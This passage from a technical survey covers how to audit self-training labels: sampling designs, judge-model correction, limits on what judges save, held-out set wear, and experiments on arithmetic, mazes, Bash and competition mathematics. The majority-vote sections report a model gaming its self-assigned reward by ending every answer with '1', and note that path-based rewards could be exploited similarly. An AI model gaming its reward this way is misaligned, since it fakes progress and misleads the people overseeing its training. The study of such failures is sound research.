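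Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on school mathematics problems made by putting new names and numbers into templates. The standard deviation of a small Qwen model's score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 with ten problems from each of ten templates. The usual 95% intervals did not widen, and they contained the true score only 51% of the time. In the pilot data, the correlation between problems from the same template was *ρ* = 0.74. This gives a design effect of 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The standard deviation grew more than this implies, because the sample from 100 templates covered much of a limited pool and so varied less than the formula assumes. After adjusting for this, Qiu predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor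 of 3.49, and it grew by 3.52 on templates that the pilot had not used.

Programming tasks from the same code repository were much less alike. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole collection.

Systematic errors can push *ρ* towards 1. Suppose an auditor checks 60 labels, ten from each of six templates, and finds them all correct. If the model treats every variant of a template alike, the 60 checks are only as informative as six, and the error rate could still be as high as 39%. In such cases it's better to check one label from each of many templates than many labels from a few.

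### Sampling by difficulty and problem type

A random sample can also miss a rare kind of problem. If the model's errors are all on one kind that makes up 2% of the batch, 149 random checks give a 95% chance of seeing that kind at least once. One wrong answer won't reveal a pattern, though, and the same chance of seeing at least three cases takes 313 checks.

Stratified sampling ensures that the audit covers every difficulty level or problem type. The auditor divides the labels into these groups, or strata, and checks a random sample from each. The auditor then estimates the overall error rate by multiplying each group's error rate by its share of the batch and adding the results.

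The table compares two ways of dividing 300 checks across a batch of 10,000 sums labelled by the carry model. It gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

| Sums | Share of batch | Wrong labels | Checks in proportion to share | Equal checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 digits | 80% | 9% | 240 (±3.6) | 100 (±5.6) |
| 10 digits | 15% | 35% | 45 (±13.9) | 100 (±9.3) |
| 20 digits | 5% | 60% | 15 (±24.8) | 100 (±9.6) |
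| Whole batch | 100% | 15.5% | 300 (±3.8) | 300 (±4.7) |

The proportional sample estimates the overall rate slightly more precisely, and both samples come close to the ±4.1 of a plain random sample. But the proportional sample provides very little information about 20-digit sums, which are the newest and most likely to be wrong. An auditor looking for drift would usually prefer the equal split, or even more checks at the top level, if the extra work of hard checks is manageable.

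Separate error rates for each length also prevent a false impression of drift. If the next batch contains more 20-digit sums, its overall error rate will rise even if the model is no worse at any length. Comparing the batches length by length, or giving each length the same weight in both batches, removes this effect.

With the equal split, about 104 of the 300 checked labels (35%) are wrong. This is more than twice the true rate because the sample contains far too many long sums. Weighting by share corrects the estimate to 15.5%.

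About 19% of three-digit sums have a tens or hundreds column that adds up to 9, and the carry model gets 47% of those wrong. An auditor who checks 100 of these sums should find about 47 errors, compared with nine in a random sample of 100. Targeted checks like this are a good way to collect examples of an error, but 47% is not the error rate of the batch. To estimate that rate, the auditor also needs random checks from the other 81%. If 100 such checks find no errors, the error rate there could still be 3%, which would add as much as 2.4 percentage points to the total.

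When labels have different probabilities of selection, the general method is to weight each checked label by one divided by its probability. Weighting can't correct for labels that have no chance of selection. In one of Qiu's designs, all 40 tasks came from a single repository, and nine of the 12 repositories were too small to qualify, so no reweighting could give an unbiased score for the full collection. An auditor who checks only labels with low agreement has the same problem, because the carry model's wrong sums have full agreement, so the auditor would never check them.

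### Correcting a judge model

A judge model is a language model that grades answers in place of a person. It can grade every label in a batch, but its average grade may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of expert labels to measure and remove that bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a general method for combining many predictions with a few reliable measurements.

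Suppose a judge passes 95% of 10,000 labels. The judge also grades a separate random sample of 300 labels from the same source, and experts then check that sample. They overturn 12 of the judge's passes and agree with all its other verdicts.

1. The judge's average is 95%.
2. In the expert sample, the judge's pass rate is 12/300, or 4 percentage points, too high.
3. The corrected estimate of label accuracy is 95 − 4 = 91%.

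The 95% margin of error has one part for each sample:

1.96 · √(*σ*²<sub>diff</sub>/*n* + *σ*²<sub>judge</sub>/*N*)

*σ*²<sub>diff</sub> is the variance of the difference between the judge's and the experts' verdicts (0.04 × 0.96), and *n* is 300. *σ*²<sub>judge</sub> is the variance of the judge's verdicts (0.95 × 0.05), and *N* is 10,000. The margin is ±2.3 points. Experts alone would also have estimated 91%, but with a margin of ±3.2 points. The corrected estimate has a narrower margin because it depends mainly on how much the judge's mistakes vary, rather than on how much the labels vary in accuracy.

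The interval can be valid even if the judge is inaccurate, but only if the experts' sample represents the batch and the auditor doesn't use the same expert labels to improve the judge's instructions. Doing so would make the judge look better on those 300 than on the other 10,000.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the experts overturned 12 passes and 12 fails, the errors would cancel, leaving an estimate of 95% with a margin of ±3.2, compared with ±2.5 from the experts alone. The standard remedy is to give the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with the experts'. With the best weight, the combined estimate is always at least as precise as the one from the experts alone.

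### The factor-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many expert labels a judge can save. They proved that no unbiased method can make *n* expert labels worth more than

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then proved that *r*² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives correct answers. In that case, a judge can at best double the value of the expert labels. If an audit needs 400 expert labels without a judge, it still needs at least 200 with one, however many labels the judge grades.

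When a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, experts have to measure the judge's mistakes, which is almost as much work as measuring the model's. Suppose 91% of the labels are right, and a judge fails all the wrong ones and an equal number of right ones. Its verdicts are correct 91% of the time, so it makes exactly as many mistakes as the model, and using it makes each expert label as informative as 1.8 expert labels without it. A judge that passes everything is also correct 91% of the time but doesn't help. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful.

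The theorem covers right-or-wrong scores, random sampling and methods that use only the verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the question. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, at least when auditors combine those probabilities with expert labels through prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes *ε* times as many mistakes as the model, where *ε* is below 1, the limit rises to 2/*ε*. In the example with 300 experts, the judge was wrong on 4% of labels and the model on 9%, so the limit was 4.5, while the actual gain was about 2.1.

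Dorner and colleagues tested models' right-or-wrong verdicts on a broad multiple-choice exam and a set of chatbot conversations, and found that the verdicts rarely came close to doubling the value of expert labels. The value more than doubled only when leading models of the time judged Llama-2-7b, a much weaker model. These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age.

The condition will often hold in a bootstrapping loop, because developers turn to bootstrapped labels when they have nothing better. The exception is when checking an answer is much easier than solving the problem, so even a weaker model could be a good judge. Adding more judges of similar ability helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

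Using the previous round's model as the judge is particularly risky. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the new model corrects some of the old one's errors without making new ones. Every correction counts as a disagreement, so the new model's score falls as it improves. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge ranks a set of better models in the reverse of their true order.

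### Calibration and the number of expert labels

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same statistics into a formula for planning an audit. Let *n*\* be the number of expert labels the audit would need without a judge, *N* the number of items the judge grades, and *R*² the squared correlation between judge and experts. The number of expert labels is then

*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)

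With *R*² = 0.7 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 expert labels give the same precision as 200 expert labels alone. More judge ratings could save at most five more expert labels, because *n* can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60. But if the judge is no better than the model, Dorner and colleagues' limit caps *R*² at 0.5, so the audit needs at least 100 expert labels. The auditor has to estimate *R*² from a pilot sample, and too high an estimate leaves the audit with too few expert labels.

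Kim also considers a judge that is reliable on one type of item and unreliable on another. With 500 items of each type and *R*² of 0.8 and 0.3, the design with the fewest expert labels uses 33 for the first type and 61 for the second, or 94 in total. A badly chosen split needs 195 for the same precision. The benefit over an even split is much smaller, reaching 12.9% when *R*² was 0.8 and 0.1 but barely 2% when it was 0.6 and 0.3.

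Another approach estimates the judge's two error rates separately. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from medical screening:

label accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

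In the example with 300 expert labels, the judge passed all 273 right labels and failed 15 of the 27 wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.56. The formula again gives 91%, but the estimate is less precise. Their variance formula, before adjustments for small samples, gives a margin of ±3.1 points, almost as wide as with expert labels alone, because the specificity rests on only 27 wrong labels. They recommend running a small pilot, then collecting more expert labels of whichever kind, right or wrong, contributes more uncertainty.

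The formula's advantage appears when label accuracy changes. If accuracy falls to 70% in the next round and the judge's two error rates stay the same, the judge passes 83% of the labels. Subtracting the old correction of 4 points gives 79%, while the formula gives the correct 70%.

A judge may miss more errors as problems get harder. If its specificity drops to one third, it passes 90% of the labels, and using the old specificity in the formula gives an estimate of 82% correct when the true figure is 70%. Each difficulty level therefore needs new expert labels, unless there is good evidence that the judge's error rates have not changed.

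With few expert labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits these rates to a range that the expert labels make plausible, and estimates them together with the model's failure rate. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that don't group answers into strata. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative. These gains are useful, but experts still have a lot of labelling to do.

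### How held-out sets wear out

A held-out set gives an unbiased score for a model that developers chose without using that set. If they use the scores to choose a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), the winner's score is probably too high. Suppose developers test 20 checkpoints on 300 problems, and each checkpoint has a true accuracy of 90%. The standard error is 1.7 points, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the winner would score about 93%. Checkpoints from the same training run make many of the same mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller in practice.

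Reusing held-out problems can inflate scores much more if each decision builds on earlier scores. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 random answer sheets for a test of 300 two-choice questions and learns only each sheet's total score. The best sheet will score about 57%. If they instead flip every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then take the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets, the result will score about 68% on these questions but still 50% on new ones.

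A bootstrapping loop can accidentally overfit to its held-out problems if developers use the held-out scores to set the filter, choose the next difficulty level and decide when to stop. The score may then stay high while accuracy on new problems falls. The usual corrections for multiple comparisons are not enough, because they assume the list of comparisons was fixed in advance.

The simplest remedy is to use one set of problems for everyday decisions and keep another for a single final test. That works badly when the loop has many rounds that each need an independent check. If a program can generate new problems with known answers, as in arithmetic, developers can use fresh ones each round.

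The reusable holdout lets developers get more tests from a limited supply of trusted problems. They split the problems at random into an open set, which they can use freely, and a guarded set that only a program can access. For each checkpoint, the program compares the scores on the two sets.

1. If they differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the program returns the score on the open set. The developers learn almost nothing about the guarded problems.
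2. If they differ by more, the open set has probably worn out. The program returns the guarded score with noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget of such answers.
3. When the budget is used up, developers have to replace the guarded set.

The noise hides the influence of any single guarded problem, so developers can't gradually fit the model to the set. It also hides small changes in accuracy. With thousands of problems the noise can be small, but with 300, where the standard error is already 1.7 points, it may hide the drift that the audit is meant to find.

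## Experiments where every label can be checked

When a program can compute every true answer, researchers can score whole batches of labels in each round without relying on small samples or fallible experts. Lee and colleagues did this for loops that label each harder problem directly, and Shin and colleagues did it for loops that compose labels from simpler answers.

### Voting on multiplication and mazes

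Lee and colleagues first trained their multiplication models on 5 million correct examples with factors of up to five digits. Each answer included the intermediate steps. Going straight to two six-digit factors worked badly, so they lengthened one factor by one digit each round. Without a filter, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit problems was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

Discarding short outputs helped. The four-out-of-five vote helped more, raising label accuracy on 5-by-6-digit problems from 31% to 93.3%. With both filters, the models were almost perfect on 6-by-6-digit problems in round 7 and on 9-by-9-digit problems in round 31.

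The vote gets 93.3% of its kept labels right by discarding most of the problems. It keeps a right answer only when at least four of the five models gave it. Since the models are right 31% of the time, this can happen on at most 39% of the problems (0.31/0.8). Including the few wrong labels, the vote kept at most about 42%. The problems it dropped were probably harder on average, and the 93.3% doesn't apply to them.

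Voting also depends on differences between the models. In the main experiment, each of the five models trained on its own bootstrapped labels. When they all trained on one shared set, voting worked less well on longer factors, probably because the models had learned some of the same mistakes. Giving a single model five times as many unfiltered labels made it worse.

For the maze experiments, Lee and colleagues used networks of numbered points with exactly one direct route between any two. The first model learned routes of up to nine steps through 30 points, and each round made the routes one step longer. Without a filter, the labels got worse until the loop collapsed. When all three models had to agree on a label, the loop kept working up to 30 steps. In a second version, the routes stayed at nine steps while the mazes grew by three points per round, and the vote kept label accuracy above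 99.7%.

The vote did about as well as an oracle verifier, a program that checked each route against the maze. This is good evidence that self-filtering can work without outside answers, at least where there are many different ways to go wrong. However, the verifier could accept a detour. It checked that each step joined two neighbouring points and that the route ended at the goal, but not whether the route visited any point twice.

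Checking only the steps worked much better than checking only the end. The question names the goal, so a model can write it at the end of an impossible route. An audit of final answers alone could have a similar weakness if they are easy to guess.

### Error avalanches

An error avalanche occurs when small errors in one round's labels lead to more errors in the next, until the model's performance collapses. Zhang and Parkes (2023) coined the term in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*. They trained a 582-million-parameter model on correct sums of up to six digits, then let it label longer ones. To label a sum, the model removed one digit at a time and guessed the full answer after each step, and the most common guess became the label. The model also solved equivalent versions of each question, and the label was discarded if the answers disagreed too much. With these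 checks, the model learned to add 29-digit numbers with at least 98% accuracy, but accumulated errors eventually ended the training.

Lee and colleagues looked for the same effect in sums written with the units digit first. They compared the accuracy of each batch of labels with the retrained model's accuracy on sums one digit longer, which was usually lower. This doesn't prove that wrong labels caused the new errors, since longer sums may be harder anyway. So they also corrupted labels on purpose, at round 5 or round 20, and measured accuracy five rounds later. They used four kinds of corruption:

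- replacing the answer with a random number of the same length
- changing the last three digits by one, up or down
- deleting one to three of the last three digits
- changing digits and then deleting some.

The last three kinds imitate the model's own mistakes. Its wrong digits were usually off by one, and its missing digits were mostly near the end of the answer. These structured errors did more harm than random numbers. In every case the model tolerated errors up to some threshold and collapsed beyond it, and the threshold was higher at round 20 than at round 5. One possible reason is that later models also generalized better, adding numbers with over 99% accuracy at more of the longer, unseen lengths.

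In a separate test, Lee and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the labels for 19-digit sums with random numbers, and the model still performed well. At 80%, the right digit at each position appears in the 20% of labels that are intact and, by chance, in a tenth of the others, for a total of 28%. Each wrong digit appears in only about 8%. The right digit is therefore still the most common, so a model that always writes the most probable digit can learn the correct sum.

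When errors are always one up or one down, the right digit stops being the most common at a lower corruption rate. Suppose every corrupted label has a wrong digit at a given position, half of them one too high and half one too low. Once more than two thirds of the labels are corrupt, each of the two wrong digits is more common there than the right one.

The model's own labels also did more damage than randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors do more harm when they push training in the same direction. An error rate found to be safe with random noise is therefore likely to be too high for bootstrapped labels.

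More labels don't help if the labels are bad. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits and let each label between 10,000 and 1 million 11-digit sums. Models that started below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums got worse as the number of labels grew, even though the number of training steps on such sums stayed the same. The better models showed no clear pattern. Training on a larger set exposes a model to a greater variety of wrong sums instead of repeating the same few.

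Wrong labels can also become fixed in the model without causing an avalanche. The model got worse over time on the 19-digit sums it had mislabelled, but it could still learn longer sums, apparently treating the memorized mistakes as exceptions. Asking a later model to recheck its old labels is therefore a poor audit, because it may repeat what it memorized. Testing it on new sums of the same length is a better way to check whether it has learned to add numbers that long.

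### Labels built from smaller answers

Shin and colleagues compared composed labels with direct self-labelling, in which the model answers the whole problem at once. The table shows four of their tasks. The Bash task uses Bash, a language for typing commands to a computer, in which a pipeline passes each command's output to the next.

| Task | Starting problems | Largest problems labelled | How the rule builds a label | Filter |
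|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 1 room | 13 rooms, round 12 | Joins the routes through the rooms | None |
| Addition | 3–7 digits | 23 digits, round 8 | Joins the sums of shorter blocks | Rejects sums with a carry between blocks |
| Longest run of one symbol | 6–10 symbols | 83 symbols, round 8 | Takes the longer of the runs in two parts | Rejects strings with the same symbol on both sides of the join |
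| Bash pipelines | 1 command | 4 commands, round 3 | Joins the commands | Rejects labels with invalid syntax |

The Bash experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model with about 2 billion parameters. The other three experiments used models with 14 million parameters. To score a Bash label, the researchers ran it on 24 inputs and compared its outputs with a reference pipeline's.

The next table gives label accuracy in the first and last rounds. For the first three tasks, each figure covers only problems of the sizes added in that round.

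| Task | Composed labels, first → last round | Direct labels, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 99.1% → 93.8% | 0% → 0% |
| Addition, unfiltered | 38.0% → 3.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Addition, filtered | above 96% throughout | 0% → 0% |
| Longest run, unfiltered | 94.5% → 89.5% | 87.1% → 54.9% |
| Longest run, filtered | above 96% throughout | 87.1% → 54.9% |
| Bash pipelines | 90.6% → 80.6% | 7.9% → 0.5% |

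Composed labels were better in every task, but the reasons for their errors differed. In unfiltered addition, the rule caused almost all the errors. In the last round, 83.5% of the labels across all the new lengths were wrong, and 83.3% would have been wrong even with correct parts. Longer sums have more blocks and so more places where a carry can cross between them. The final model averaged 93.7% on sums of 8 to 23 digits with the filter and 33.5% without it. An audit in the first round would have found that most of the unfiltered labels were wrong.

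In grid navigation, the labels became less accurate mainly because they covered more rooms. With two rooms, 0.9% of the labels were wrong, or about 0.45% per room. With 13 rooms, 6.2% were wrong, or about 0.48% per room. (The 4.7% given earlier is from a separate set of runs, averaged over three random seeds.) The error rate per room barely changed, so most of the drift came from the added rooms rather than from repeated training. An auditor who compared only the overall rates might wrongly conclude that retraining had damaged the model.

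### When labels and model accuracy diverge

Label accuracy can fall while the model improves. The Bash labels became less accurate as the pipelines grew from two commands to four, but between the first and third rounds the model's accuracy on six-command pipelines rose by 21.4 percentage points, to about 83%. Labels can also be much more accurate than the model trained on them. In the last round of grid navigation, 93.8% of the 13-room labels were right, but the final model solved only 47% of 13-room grids when it had to give the whole route at once. Spot checks of labels therefore can't replace testing the model on held-out problems.

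The accuracy of the first model matters a great deal. Shin and colleagues ran the grid loop from versions of the model with more or less initial training:

| Initial accuracy on one room | Wrong labels with 2 rooms, round 1 | Wrong labels with 13 rooms, round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 95.0% | 10.3% | 32.2% |
| 90.4% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| 79.9% | 38.1% | 77.1% |

Accuracies of 99.4% and 95.0% may both look good enough to start a loop, but the second led to almost seven times as many wrong labels on the largest grids. By the usual formula for comparing two error rates, about 220 test problems per model would distinguish them. Testing at the easiest level is worthwhile because anchors take the least effort to produce there and small errors multiply later.

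The two studies seem to disagree about direct self-labelling in addition. Lee and colleagues trained a model on sums of up to 10 digits, and with the length filter it went on to learn 70-digit sums. Shin and colleagues tried the same filter and schedule on models that were trained on 3 to 7 digits and could already add 8-digit numbers. These models learned 9-digit sums in the first round and made no progress in the next 15. From 10 digits onwards, their labels were mostly wrong but had the right length, so the filter kept them. With composed labelling, the same models learned to add numbers of up to 23 digits, with at least 97% accuracy at every length.

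This is probably because the models differed in how far they could generalize beyond their training. Developers can't easily predict how far a model will generalize, so a filter that worked in one loop may fail in another that looks similar. A few anchors at each new length would have revealed the failure at 10 digits.

### Failures that averages hide

In the longest-run task, the model reads a string of digits and reports which digit has the longest unbroken run and how long that run is. After the last filtered round, it was right on 97.6% of random strings of 11 to 83 digits. But it failed on almost all strings in which a run crossed the join between two parts and was three digits longer than any run within either part.

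For example, the parts 20111 and 11134 each contain a run of three 1s. The joined string 2011111134 has a run of six, but the rule gives the answer as three. The filter removes this wrong label without supplying a correct one. The model did badly on strings like this one with and without the filter.

A random test would almost certainly miss this. For a crossing run to be three symbols longer than any run in either part, it must include at least three symbols on each side of the join. Those six symbols must all match, which happens at a given join in about one in 100,000 random digit strings. An auditor would need about 300,000 random strings for a 95% chance of seeing one such case. If the model failed on every such string, its average accuracy would fall by only 0.001 percentage points.

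Spot checks of the filtered labels would not help either, because between 98.8% and 99.8% of them were correct in every round. The unfiltered labels were less accurate but more informative, since an auditor could have traced their errors to the join. Stratified sampling by string length would also miss the problem, because long runs across the middle are rare at every length. Shin and colleagues found it by building strings with such runs. The gap is negligible for random digits but could be serious for data with many long repeats.

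Lee and colleagues found a milder version of this in their addition experiments. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so they built a test with at least 500 sums for each chain length. After ten rounds, a model that wrote sums in the ordinary order got only 80% right when the carry passed through all 20 digits, while a model that wrote the units digit first remained nearly perfect.

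In the Bash experiment, the model had learned all 119 commands individually, but Shin and colleagues left 30 of them out of every training pipeline. They then tested it on pipelines of two to six commands.

| Commands in the test pipeline | Average accuracy after three rounds |
|---|---|
| All used in training pipelines | 88% |
| One left out of training pipelines | 73% |
| All left out of training pipelines | 46% |

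The model could still write the missing commands correctly on their own, so testing single commands would have shown no problem. It had learned something general about pipelines, since direct self-labelling stayed near zero on all three tests. But an audit that used only the commands from the training pipelines would have measured 88% accuracy and missed the much lower accuracy on the other commands.

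Missing labels don't always cause failure. The addition filter removed every sum with a carry between blocks, but the model could still solve such sums. Shin and colleagues suggest that it had learned to carry within blocks and applied the same operation elsewhere. In the longest-run task, the model would have had to produce answers that no composed label contained. This explanation is plausible but would be hard to apply in advance to a subject like chemistry. It is safer to list the kinds of problem the filter removes and write some anchors for each.

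### Tasks without an exact scale or answer

Researchers can use experiments like these to find the round and difficulty level at which labels start to go wrong, and which filter lets the errors through. They can also test causes by changing the labels and running the loop again. But these experiments need an exact scale of difficulty, which most subjects don't have. Even the number of digits is an imperfect measure, since a short sum with many carries may be harder than a longer one without any. Lee and colleagues found that the difficulty schedule was crucial, and they say that defining difficulty in mathematics or language is still an open problem.

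Shin and colleagues also supplied the rule for dividing and recombining every problem. Finding such a rule for a research question might be the hardest part, and without one there are no composed labels to test.

Measurements are less clear when people have to supply the answers. Shin and colleagues also used questions that require several facts in sequence, such as the year in which the person who issued a certain proclamation died. The composed labels of their largest model, with 9 billion parameters, were 65.2% correct on two-step questions and 70.5% correct on four-step questions. The higher accuracy may not be a real improvement, because the share of labels with a correct final answer but a mismatched intermediate one rose from 8.9% to 36.8%. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since the scoring accepted alternative names for final answers but not for intermediate ones. The figures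 therefore don't measure how often the model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares training on puzzles that have exact answers with training on problems that mostly don't. In the puzzles, some people always tell the truth and others always lie, and the model has to work out who is who. Difficulty is measured by the number of people. The model judged its own solutions and learned to prefer those it marked correct. For Gemma 3 4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, one round of this training raised accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%. Judging the same model's solutions against the true answers instead raised it to 46.6%, about 6 points higher than with the model's own judgements.

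The difference also depended on the model and the method. When a 12-billion-parameter version criticized and revised its solutions before training on them, it reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% when the preferred solutions were chosen using the true answers. The error rates and thresholds measured on 14-million-parameter models may therefore not apply to much larger ones, even on tasks with exact answers.

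Qi and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 20,000 reasoning problems, including proofs and scientific questions that a program can't check. It gained only 1.6 points on a standard set of mathematics problems and 2.9 on word problems with tables. The model may have judged its solutions badly, or the training problems may have been too different from the test problems. Without true answers for the training problems, Qi and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

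## Audits of self-training on mathematics problems

Answers to competition mathematics problems are harder to check than arithmetic but easier than questions that only people can judge. Each problem has a definite answer, but no simple program computes it, so an auditor needs an answer key or a judge model. Researchers have traced how two kinds of self-training loop fail on such problems. In the simpler kind, people supply the problems and training rewards the model for agreeing with its own majority vote. In the other, the model also writes the problems.

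### Training on the majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the simpler loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized for mathematics. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw 16 problems and sample 32 answers to each.
2. Take the most common final answer to each problem as its label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
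4. Compare each reward with the average of the other 31, then make answers that beat it more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose 20 of the 32 answers agree. Each of these 20 gets a reward of 1 while the other 31 answers average 0.61, so training raises its probability with a weight of 0.39. Each of the remaining 12 gets 0 while the other 31 average 0.65, so training lowers its probability with a weight of 0.65. The majority therefore tends to grow, whether or not it is right.

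The researchers used three sets of training problems and measured accuracy on three other competition sets. Each run's peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's. Training on voted answers worked about as well as training on correct answers when the problems were 12,000 from the standard MATH collection or 919 from past rounds of the American AIME competition. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that scattered wrong votes can largely cancel out.

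In self-training on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy on the held-out problems at first rose as fast as it did in training on correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept improving the model. At 16 problems per step, the peak came about halfway through the first pass over the problems.

The self-assigned reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, also jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

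Ending every response to every problem with 1 is the best possible strategy under the reward, because the responses all agree and all earn full marks. The rewards then no longer differ, so training does not push the model away from its template.

Shafayat and colleagues suspect that hard problems speed up the collapse because learning to give consistent answers is easier than learning to solve them. Hard problems also make it easier for a template answer to win the vote. If 4 of 32 answers are 1 and no other answer appears more than three times, 1 becomes the label. A model that habitually answers 1 could mislabel many problems this way, and these errors would all push training in the same direction. The MATH run also collapsed when training continued beyond two passes, so difficulty isn't the only factor.

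### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped self-training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was then close to its best, because it peaked at nearly the same step on every set. A sample of this size is too small to reliably detect a change of one or two percentage points, but the collapse in accuracy after the peak was much larger.

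Fixed labels also kept training stable. The original model labelled every problem once by majority vote, and the researchers kept those labels throughout. The trained model was about as accurate as one trained on fresh votes. Answering 1 was now rewarded only where the original majority answer was 1, so the template no longer earned full marks.

A third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. Choosing the problems with the strongest majorities worked and needs no answer key. The model did not collapse in three passes and became about as accurate as one trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. The researchers note that it might still collapse with longer training. This remedy also leaves out the hard problems that bootstrapping is supposed to reach.

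The collapse occurs in more than one model and outside mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority voting on several Qwen and Llama models, and only the mathematics-specialized Qwen improved. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output. Rewarding the model's certainty instead of its agreement with the majority answer led to collapse in every setting.

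Wrong labels can do less harm when they stay fixed during training. In separate runs, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models got worse in those subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. A high error rate therefore doesn't always ruin training, but labels chosen by a vote that changes with the model can ruin it even when most early votes are useful.

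Without an answer key, developers can still check for a template by measuring the share of problems that have the same winning answer. If that share jumps from 3% to 40%, the model has probably found a template. This check would miss errors that vary from problem to problem, such as the carry model's.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, also warn that majority voting would reward a model for answering 0 to everything. Their method instead rewards the path to the answer. After each reasoning step, it calculates which of the sampled answers the model now gives the highest probability. A response scores well if its own final answer ranks first after most steps and stays first from an early step. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this gave 51.2% accuracy on a standard set of competition problems, compared with 51.8% for a common method that uses correct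 answers.

But a model that had settled on the answer 0 before it started reasoning would get a perfect path score. Only a separate bonus for less predictable reasoning steps discourages this. The path score may be harder to exploit than a plain vote, but it still comes from the model itself.

### Letting the model write the questions

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the list of problems as well. R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a questioner that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers them. Each round works as follows:

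1. The solver answers each new question ten times. Let *s* be the share of answers that match the most common one. The questioner earns 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, minus a penalty for repeating itself, and trains on this reward for five steps.
2. The questioner writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each ten times, and the majority answer becomes the bootstrapped label.
3. A filter keeps questions with middling agreement, between 3 and 7 matching answers out of ten in Huang and colleagues' description. (A later audit gives the range of *s* as 0.3 to 0.8.)
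4. The solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps, earning a reward when it matches the label.

The questioner's reward is highest when the solver's answers split evenly. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree, and zero if all ten agree. This is meant to produce questions at the edge of the solver's ability, where it has the most to learn.

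This design blocks the template collapse. If the solver always answered 1, its answers to each question would all match, so the questioner would receive no reward and the filter would discard every question. However, the solver's answers can also vary because a question is contradictory or ambiguous, and the reward doesn't distinguish such a question from a hard one.

Huang and colleagues argue that filtering out questions with very low agreement improves the data, because such agreement often means a question is badly posed or its label is unreliable. Over three rounds, R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, by about 6.5 points on seven mathematics benchmarks.

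### Label accuracy by round

To audit the labels, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, answer 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated its answers as correct. In another analysis, they used Google's Gemini as the judge. The table gives both results for the 4-billion-parameter model, along with its average score on the mathematics benchmarks.

| Round | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini | Benchmark average |
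|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The labels got worse in every round, while the benchmark average kept rising until round three. The two judges differ by 8 points in round one and 14 in round three, so the exact label quality is uncertain, though the decline is clear. The samples also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

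The decline seems to be mainly due to harder questions. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the round-one solver was right on 59% of the first round's questions and 47% of the third round's. The round-three solver scored 50.5% on the third round's questions, so the solver had not become worse.

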